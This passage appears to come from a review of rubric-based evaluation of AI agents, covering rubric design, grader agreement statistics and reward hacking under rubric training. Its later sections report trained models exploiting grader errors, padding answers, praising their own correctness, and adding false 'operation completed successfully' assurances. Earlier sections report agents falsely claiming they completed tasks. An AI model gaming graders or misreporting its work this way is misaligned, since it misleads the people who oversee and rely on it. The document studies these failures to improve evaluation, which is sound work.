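*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives three reasons why a reference solution may fail a criterion: the requirement is unnecessary, the reference has a real shortcoming, or the grader is wrong. All three could apply here, so an evaluator should have practitioners decide which reason applies to each criterion that the human work missed. Deleting those criteria would give the professionals a perfect score but could also remove standards they should have met.

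Until someone does this, 100 is a poor benchmark for professional quality, and an agent that scores 70 isn't necessarily 30% short of it. Dividing 70 by 73.7 doesn't show that the agent is 95% as good, either. The humans did best on data accuracy and compliance, while Qoder did best on analytical depth and disclosing risks, and a client might care much more about one pair of strengths than the other.

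### Criteria that a model writes for each task

A model can write a rubric from the task description in seconds, with no experts or documents. In *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, March 2026), a model chooses five dimensions for each type of task, weights them and describes what scores from 1 to 5 would look like on each. For software repairs, it chose understanding the issue, finding the right code, correctness, test coverage and keeping the change small. The grader then scores each step of the agent's run on each dimension.

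With GPT-4o as the grader, the best version had an average correlation of 0.77 with experts' judgments on three benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for the same model without a rubric. Repeated gradings of the same runs were consistent, with a reliability of about 0.83 out of 1, but this doesn't show that the grades were correct. Tool accuracy was the most reliable dimension, at 0.91, and correctness the least, at 0.79.

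The best version also sets a minimum score for each dimension. Without one, a run that scores 5, 5 and 1 could pass on its average.

The automatic checks on the rubric are much weaker. A program confirms that the dimensions have sufficiently different names, that the weights add up to 1, and that every score has a description. A rubric that required something irrelevant could pass all three checks. This is a concern because, according to *FinProBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a 27% gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics in *RubricBench*.

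Rosset and colleagues developed a grader for web agents and attribute roughly half of its improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

One fault was that the model invented requirements. A user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by the performers on Spotify. The model added criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, which the user hadn't requested. The agent scored 5/9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5/6 and passed the 0.8 threshold. The fix was to tell the model to include only what the task required and not to add criteria about information the user hadn't asked for.

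Another fault was penalising one error several times. An agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys, find the one with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. Suppose the three parts are worth 3, 3 and 4 points, and the agent does everything else correctly. If it also loses the net worth points because of the wrong name, it scores 3/10. The researchers instead judge each step on the information the agent had at the time, which would give 7/10. The user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so the outcome score should be a failure either way.

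When the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same request, it also fitted its criteria to what the agent had done. Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight that includes a cabin bag, and the agent reports a fare without checking the baggage rules. A model that has already seen this run might write the criterion "reports a flight and its price" and leave out the bag. The finished grader therefore writes its rubric before it receives the run.

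Later, an AI agent revising the grader found that some criteria measured the wrong thing. For example, if a user asks how many people work remotely, the number of remote job adverts doesn't answer the question, even if the count is correct. The agent added a rule that each criterion must test exactly what the user asked about.

### Criteria from observed runs

A model that writes criteria without seeing any runs can't tailor them to a particular run, but it may miss behaviour that nobody would think to ask about. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from what agents did. Eight models attempted 17 everyday tasks three times each, producing 408 runs. Three researchers and three models then read all the runs and proposed 716 ways in which the agents differed. Each researcher spent more than 20 hours on this. The researchers then merged the proposals into 23 behavioural axes.

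Each axis has a definition, a set of labels and a rule about what evidence to use. One axis records whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, afterwards, both or never. The researchers tested the axes on 408 runs from 17 new tasks. A simple classifier using only the labels correctly identified which of two models had produced a run 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

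The axes describe behaviour but do not rank it. One parent who wants to limit a child's tablet use may welcome a question about the device, while another may just want instructions. Someone has to decide what users need before an axis can become a criterion. It is easier to decide that agents should state their assumptions, because a traveller without a car might otherwise book a hotel before discovering that the agent's plan requires a car.

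This method also can't find a fault that every agent shares, since it looks for differences between agents. If none of the eight models ever checked a hotel's cancellation terms, the method would not produce an axis for checking them. The evaluator still needs an expert, or at least some human work to compare against.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) writes criteria from an agent's runs during training. The agent attempts each task six times. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the request, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. It then scores all six attempts against this list, and a program drops any criterion that none of them failed. Using the same list limits the bias that Rosset and colleagues found, because a criterion that favours one attempt also applies to the other five, but it may not help if all six make the same mistake.

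The evidence for changing the criteria during training is mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps:

| Training method | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Changing criteria | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Fixed criteria, with credit for individual steps | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Changing criteria, with credit for individual steps | 85.3% | 61.5% |

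On their own, the changing criteria helped slightly on ordinary tasks and hurt slightly on harder ones. They helped more when the training also assigned credit to the steps that had met or failed each criterion.

These rubrics aren't suitable for a benchmark. Dropping a criterion that all six attempts met does no harm when comparing those six, but a different agent might fail that criterion. The criteria also change as the agent improves, so two scores of 0.6 a week apart may reflect different work.

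### Four questions about each criterion

A rubric can combine criteria from all of these sources. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) classifies criteria on four axes, which are roughly what the grader looks at (evaluation surface), how it checks (verification mechanism), how its verdict affects the score (scoring semantics) and where the criterion came from (criterion origin).

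For the charity's rule that each donation appears exactly once, the surface is the final database, and the mechanism is a program that compares that database with the bank file. The criterion could be scored as met or unmet, with failure as a gate. Its origin is a duplicate in an earlier run. The axes are independent, so an expert could have proposed the same criterion instead, and a model could have checked it.

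Answering the four questions for every line of the rubric makes some gaps easier to see. For example, if every criterion is graded only from the agent's final report, the grader can't tell when that report is false.

### Control submissions and pilots

Steunebrink also recommends control submissions and a pilot with human graders. A control submission is one whose correct result the evaluator already knows. Nagl makes a similar proposal for legal exams, where the rubric and the model that applies it would first have to pass a test on answers with known outcomes. For the charity, useful controls might be:

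| Control submission | Correct result | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| An empty database and an empty report | No points | A criterion rewards doing nothing |
| Staff's checked records for the week | Full marks | A requirement is unnecessary, or the grader is wrong |
| The same records with one donation entered twice | Only the criterion about donations fails | Two criteria overlap |
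| Correct records entered in an unusual order | Full marks | A criterion demands a particular method |

In *EvidenceAgentBench*'s empty control, the grader receives every criterion with no answer and must mark each one "not met". *AGIBenchmark* uses controls that make specific mistakes, such as acting on outdated information. It also checks its scoring program against a second one. In one run, an agent changed a protected item and then changed it back. The rubric counted any change as a violation, but the second program compared only the final state. Differences like this reveal rules that two careful people can read differently.

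Piloting a rubric with human annotators does the same for criteria that need judgment. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators graded customer service conversations from τ²-bench. After a meeting about the criteria, the researchers told annotators to judge compliance with company policy by the state at the end of the conversation. When they settled the remaining disagreements, they added a rule that the agent must still carry out a request if the customer confirms it and then leaves. They kept every version of the instructions, so readers can see what changed.

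Instructions that work for people may not work for a model. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, revised its descriptions of each score until its human annotators agreed closely. A model using the same descriptions didn't match the annotators' scores well enough, so the researchers wrote a separate set for it. The pilot should therefore include whichever grader will do the final scoring.

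### Freezing the rubric

Once the pilot results are good enough, the evaluator freezes the criteria, weights, grader and instructions. The final scores should come from new runs, since the evaluator adjusted the rubric to suit the pilot runs.

Changing any part later can change the ranking, even when the change is an improvement. Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* and found that one correct, announced fix to a grader had reordered the agents. In another case, a newer grader misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error. If the charity's evaluator finds a fault after the freeze, they should release a new version, regrade every saved run with it, and publish the old and new scores side by side.

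## How reliably graders apply a rubric

A frozen rubric can still give wrong scores if the grader can't see what a criterion asks about. Suppose a rubric requires an agent to build an Excel model with live formulas, lay it out clearly and email it to a client. Graders differ in how much of this they can check:

| What the grader receives | Formulas | Layout | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | The agent's claim | The agent's claim | The agent's claim |
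| The trajectory | The code that wrote them | The formatting commands, but not the resulting page | The call to the email tool and its reply |
| Text extracted from the files | Usually just the calculated values | Little or nothing | Nothing, unless a file records it |
| The files and applications, which it opens itself | The formula in each cell | The page as a reader would see it | The message in the sent folder |

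Lau and colleagues point out that text extraction reduces formulas to values. A cell that multiplies price by quantity to get 6,592 and a cell where someone typed 6,592 both come out as "6,592". A sent email may leave no file, in which case a grader that receives only the changed files has nothing to read.

### Graders that read the record

An agent's own account of its run can mislead a grader. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the judgments of twelve model graders with those of experts on 1,302 web runs. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a grader that had no screenshots accepted the claim.

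At least 30% of the runs that each grader passed were failures. The graders used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were right about 83.8% of the runs they passed, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. Like other brittle checks, they rejected correct answers that took an unexpected form.

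These errors changed which agent looked better. On WebArena, experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. The fixed rules put Qwen ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did a GPT-4o grader, by 52.6% to 50.0%.

Removing the agent's explanations from the record helps only partly, because the agent still chose which tool calls to make, as *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) notes. In one of its examples, an agent sends a slide deck to the group the user named. The record looks like a routine internal email, so a grader that reads only the record reports no harm. The grader would have to look up the group's members to find out whether, for example, someone outside the company received the deck.

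### Graders that inspect the result

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared programs that check the final state with a model that selected the relevant steps of a run and read the screenshots from them. The programs matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the model matched them on 95. A screenshot of a terminal shows only part of the output, while a program can read the whole state of the application.

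When a criterion can't be turned into a program beforehand, a grading agent can look for the evidence itself. The grader in *VeriCUA* (2026) makes tens of tool and model calls per run, roughly ten times as many as a grader that makes a single request. If a recorded run holds no evidence about a requirement, the grader abstains, which is better than guessing but leaves the requirement ungraded. The extra calls don't always improve grading. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared published scores and found that the gains from grading agents were uneven.

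### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how accurate a grader is, evaluators compare its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the share of criteria on which they agree, but two graders who mark most criteria as met will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 66% of the criteria as met, and they agree on 85% of them. If they had marked the criteria at random at those rates, they would have agreed on (0.66 × 0.66) + (0.34 × 0.34), or 55%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. If both graders instead mark 90% of the criteria as met, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

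Accuracy, the share of a grader's verdicts that are correct, has the same weakness. If an agent met 66% of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as met is 66% accurate, but its kappa is 0. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that its grading agent agreed with people on 96.86% of criteria. That would be excellent if half of the criteria were unmet, but if 95% were met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with people on 95%.

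### Four graders on banking work

In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues published BankerVerifierBench, a dataset for testing graders, built from 2,464 criteria and 24 BankerToolBench runs. Two investment bankers judged every criterion independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82). In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

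The researchers used the dataset to compare three existing graders with their own, Gandalf. Handshake AI made BankerToolBench, BankerVerifierBench and Gandalf, so Gandalf's designers knew the tasks far better than the other graders' designers did.

Gandalf is an agent that grades a copy of the finished workspace, so it can't change the original work. It has the same software and data tools as the agent it grades, and decides which files to open and what code to run for each criterion. The table compares its results with those of the other graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The personal tasks cover jobs such as managing a calendar and messaging contacts, and have 396 unpublished criteria.

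| Grader | What it sees | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost of grading the banking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools, in whatever order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a planned series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

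Because accuracy flatters a lenient grader, Dücker and colleagues focus on how well each grader finds unmet criteria. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged criteria that are really unmet) with recall (the share of unmet criteria that the grader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the banking tasks, Gandalf flagged 86% of the unmet criteria, and 87% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.864. Agent-as-a-Judge flagged 64%, and 77% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.702. Archipelago's F1 was 0.852, close enough to Gandalf's that the difference could be chance. Gandalf's verdicts agreed with the final labels slightly less than the two bankers agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.79, compared with 0.82).

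These results only partly support the idea that a grader does better with more information. Archipelago nearly matched Gandalf on the banking tasks even though text extraction loses formulas, probably because many criteria include an expected value, which the extracted text preserves. On the personal tasks it made four times as many errors, nearly all of them rejections of things the agent had done. Many of those criteria depended on whether a tool had sent a message or created an event. AutoRubric had access to those tool calls, and it came close to Gandalf on the personal tasks at less than a fifth of the cost.

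Better support for the design comes from a comparison with RewardKit, a similar grading agent that another team developed at the same time. Using GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit had an F1 of 0.884 on the banking tasks and cost 24% less than Gandalf, which had an F1 of 0.883. Handshake AI's researchers also ran this comparison, but they had no reason to favour RewardKit.

### Few false positives, many missed successes

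Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier, their grader for web agents, on two sets of runs by Fara-7B. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The table compares outcome verdicts from the Universal Verifier and two older graders. A false positive is a failed run that the grader marked as successful, and a missed success is a successful run that the grader marked as failed. Each cell gives the in-house result, then the Browserbase result.

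| Grader | Model | Kappa | False positives | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

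The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, partly because of how it handles screenshots. WebVoyager puts up to 30 screenshots into one request. The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each criterion. In one run, this revealed that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper whose summary gave 2.8%. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

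Giving the older graders a stronger model reduced their false positives but made them miss more successes. A stronger model detects more flaws, so it passes fewer bad runs. But the older graders have no rubric to show which flaws matter, so the model probably also fails good runs over details. Early versions of the Universal Verifier had a similar problem. One failed a run because the agent had assumed, without evidence, that most Coursera courses are free to audit. The expert developing the verifier then added a rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

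The choice of grader model shifts the balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting work, even when the rubric and instructions stay the same. On the in-house runs, GPT-5.2 passed none of the failures but rejected 28% of the successes. GPT-5.1 passed 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes, and its kappa was higher (0.74 compared with 0.68). Gandalf also became stricter when Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol. It wrongly accepted about 22 banking criteria instead of 115, but wrongly rejected about 266 instead of 111.

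A grader that misses successes lowers every agent's score and narrows the gaps between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks and another on 50%. A grader that passes 1% of failures and misses 32% of successes would score them at about 41% and 35%. The better agent still comes first, but the gap falls from 10 points to less than 7. The outcome rates that the Universal Verifier gave Fara-7B and GPT-5 may also be too low because of missed successes.

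### Why people changed their verdicts

Some of the missed successes may be failures that people mislabeled as successes. The Browserbase annotators first judged each run without seeing the grader's verdict, then read its verdict and reasons and could revise their own. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure.

Many of the changes seem justified. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent looked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but the grader pointed out that the filtered results showed a cheaper car than the one the agent chose. In another run, the agent found the maps the user wanted but never gave them the list. People can easily confirm such errors once someone points them out, even though they are easy to miss in a long run.

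But people may also defer to a confident explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations corrected annotators' mistakes or just persuaded them. An evaluator could test for deference by showing some annotators wrong verdicts with plausible reasons.

This matters because the kappa of 0.58 compares the grader with the revised verdicts. Against the original ones, kappa was only 0.39, and the grader failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the revised verdicts, where the kappa between annotators was 0.53, but not for the original ones, where it was 0.57. The annotators' kappa fell after the revision, although their raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, because they marked more runs as failures and this raised the agreement expected by chance. The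 grader's kappa of 0.64 on the in-house runs isn't independent evidence, because the researchers developed the grader on those runs.

Approving a grade is also easier than arriving at it independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business cases and then reviewed a model's grades. They found 96% of the model's grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.54. The experts agreed with one another about as well, so the subjectivity of the cases may explain much of the disagreement.

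### Having an AI agent design the grader

Rosset and colleagues also tried to automate the design of the grader. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, general design principles and the grader's code with all the prompts removed. The agent wrote new prompts, measured agreement on the in-house runs after each change, and had to undo any change that increased false positives.

A human expert had taken three weeks to raise kappa to about 0.7, while the agent took about a day and levelled off at around 0.55. The researchers put this at about 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors, whereas the expert's largest gains came from general rules drawn from many runs, such as the one about nitpicks.

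When the agent started from the expert's best version, it raised agreement further, but random variation makes the gain hard to measure. Identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then accepted the same changes after a repeat test showed that the earlier score had been high by chance. An agent can therefore help tune a grader, but someone should confirm the improvement on runs that neither the agent nor the expert used during development.

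### Which criteria still need people

The type of criterion can affect accuracy more than the choice of grader. These are the error rates for some of the banking criteria:

| What the grader has to check | Gandalf's errors | Range across the four graders |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number matches its source | 4.8% | 4.8% to 11.8% |
| The required sections, files and columns are there | 4.9% | 4.9% to 13.6% |
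| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 7.0% to 19.3% |
| A value matches across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1% to 28.8% |
| Fonts, colours and layout meet the specification | 16.1% | 16.1% to 25.0% |

Programs should grade anything they can check against a known final state, such as whether a refund exists. A grading agent can handle most criteria about numbers, formulas and required contents, with a person checking a sample of its verdicts. People should check many more of its verdicts on layout and consistency across files. Verdicts on instruction following also need closer checking, because in an earlier test by Lau and colleagues, Gandalf wrongly accepted 39.6% of the unmet criteria in that category, compared with 13.2% for technical correctness.

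The automatic grader in *MKA* (2026) disagreed with the majority of three experts on only 3.8% of criteria. It wrongly failed some work because it rejected equivalent wording or read the code of an interactive deliverable without running it. Graders therefore need to be able to use interactive deliverables. People are still needed to judge qualities that depend on context. *Trace2Eval* concludes that a calibrated grading agent can replace part of the manual scoring of coding work, but that nuanced judgments about users' experience still need human review.

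Better criteria can reduce the number of verdicts that need a person. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates health assistants, breaks broad principles into yes-or-no items. Its kappa with medical experts was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for a system that scored the principles as a whole. The study compared two complete systems, so the smaller items may not explain all of the difference.

Grading the same work twice with one model is a poor way to find doubtful verdicts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave identical verdicts on 99.2% of the criteria, so repeated grading would rarely reveal its mistakes. Different models agreed less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with Opus 4.6 and 0.84 with GPT-5.4. An evaluator could have two different models grade the work, send the criteria they disagree on to a person, and check a sample of the rest for mistakes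 that both models make.

### What disagreement means for small differences

Even the two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, so a score can't be exact. Suppose a grader judges 100 equally weighted criteria per task and gets 10% of them wrong, at random and equally often in both directions. The score it gives for one task will typically be off by about 3 points. Over 100 tasks, most of the errors cancel out, and the average will typically be off by about 0.3 points. The gap between two agents' averages will typically be off by about 0.4 points.

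Lau and colleagues got a similar result when they ran 500 simulations that added random errors to the verdicts on their nine models. GPT-5.4 stayed first and GPT-5.2 second every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 53.6% and 53.2%, swapped places in 6.8% of the simulations.

A benchmark that gives one pass or fail per task averages far fewer verdicts. With 100 tasks and the same 10% error rate, an agent's result would typically be off by about 3 points.

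These estimates assume that the errors are independent. If a grader keeps misreading one agent's file format, that agent loses points on every task, and adding tasks won't help. Disagreement between experts can be systematic too, since one banker may be stricter about layout than another. An evaluator should have at least two experts grade a sample of each agent's work, and should compute separate scores from each expert's verdicts. If agent A leads by two points on one expert's verdicts and agent B leads by one point on the other's, the evaluator should report a tie.

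## How training on a rubric distorts behaviour

Grading errors that largely cancel out in evaluation can accumulate in training, because the algorithm reinforces any behaviour the grader credits, including behaviour it credits by mistake.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The law's usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

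Something similar happens in schools, where teachers publish criteria to show students what good work involves, and some students learn to write to the criteria. If a history rubric gives marks for considering an opposing view, they add a paragraph that begins "Some historians disagree", whether or not they have thought about the disagreement. The education researcher Harry Torrance called this "criteria compliance" in 2007 and argued that it was displacing learning in English post-school education. Students usually have reasons to learn history besides marks, but a training algorithm adjusts an agent only to raise its score.

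An agent can gain undeserved points by exploiting either the grader's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Suppose a rubric for a market report requires a source for every figure. The agent could attach a link to each figure without checking that the linked page contains it, and a grader that doesn't open the links would give credit. A better grader would catch this. But the agent could also pad the report with fifty correctly sourced figures that the client doesn't need. If no criterion covers relevance or length, even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would give that report full marks.

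### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both kinds of distortion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and used the weighted score as the reward.

They trained the model twice on each subject, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. To check the scores, they regraded the answers with a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel did not influence the training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%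 of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated how many of them the panel rejected. Let *w* be a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Each is 0 otherwise. Adding up over all criteria and questions:

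exploitation rate = sum of (*w* × *N* × *J*) / sum of (*w* × *N*)

If the training grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
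| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the score used for training kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's score peaked at 0.38 at step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with physicians' rubrics, the model's score also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger versions of the model, at 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points.

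The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. A noisy grader sometimes credits a criterion that it rejected 25 steps earlier even though the answer has hardly changed, and such mistakes count as new credits. This may explain why the rate was already so high at the first measurement. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the verdicts of medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's errors. But the rate leaves out any wrong credit that even one panel model accepted. Each setup was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

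### Three recurring grading errors

The researchers collected 53,447 of these rejected credits and had models sort them by cause. Three types of error were about equally common. The answers in this table are invented, as are the first two criteria:

| Grading error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the patient to stop the drug and call a doctor | Tells the patient to stop the drug |
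| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the patient needs a blood test | Recommends the test without a reason |
| Accepting a related but different claim | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that blood volume rises in pregnancy |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. As training went on, the model being trained produced more and more answers that triggered errors the grader was already making, and it doesn't seem to have found new ways to exploit the grader. A developer could therefore learn a lot about what training will exploit by studying the grader's errors before training starts.

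Graders of agents could easily make the same errors. If a criterion requires an agent to correct a price in both the contract and the invoice, a grader may see the new price in the contract and mark the criterion met without checking the invoice.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether accurate grading would be enough. They compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained on medicine with the strong grader. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

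The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics encouraged longer answers, because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

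After training, the model met 60.4% of the criteria for safety warnings, up from 25.6%, but its safety rating fell slightly. An answer can meet such a criterion by ending with a disclaimer that tells the patient to see a doctor, which doesn't make the rest of the advice safer.

The comparison without the rubric still used criteria. The panel had instructions to rate concision separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who wants a thorough reference might weigh these differently. The accuracy scale also depends on the number of false claims, so a long answer can score lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to how many of the "contains something" criteria an answer met. The model may mainly have made many more claims, rather than become less accurate per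 claim. That is still bad for a patient, who can't tell which claims are false.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the weights caused, because the researchers did not retrain the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the answers stayed short.

Better grading reduced the harm. The overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak grader as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as far in science. But even with the strong grader, the trained model in science won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

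### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Regrading with three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, which makes it possible to calculate how likely the model is to write a particular answer. The method has four steps:

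1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of these answers, with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Calculate it again for the same answers, giving the model only the question.
4. Subtract:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

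The gap is normally negative, because the model is less likely to write those answers when it can't see the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the first average to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.2. The model has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

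Those answers make a good target. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it had the rubric in its instructions. Without seeing the rubric, the model trained with the weak grader reached at most about half that score.

With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score kept rising until about the end. Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops narrowing, though the benefit in these runs would have been modest. For the three model sizes trained on medicine, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score (out of 100), compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the best training score.

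The gap measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### Assurances of success

All these experiments used single written answers of at most 2,000 tokens. The model called no tools and changed no files, so the results don't show how an agent would behave over a fifty-step task. A grader that inspects the agent's files may be harder to mislead. If the grader reads the trajectory, though, the agent has far more text it can use to influence the verdict.

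Models trained on rubrics can learn to refer to the rubric or praise their own answers, which would be a particular problem in agents' reports. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions, first by having it imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, and then by reinforcement learning. By step 600, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for referring to the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length.

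One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model wrote that its answer derived the formula, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the grader gave it a perfect score. A differently trained model that wrote out some of the actual equations scored 0.648. When the same grader re-marked the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

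Training on a rubric doesn't always have this effect. The other model had started by writing its own answers and learning from the larger model's token-by-token predictions. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case closer to agents. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to simulate the environments in which agents work by predicting what a terminal, website or database would return after an agent's command. A grader scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. During training, the model learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the grader's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

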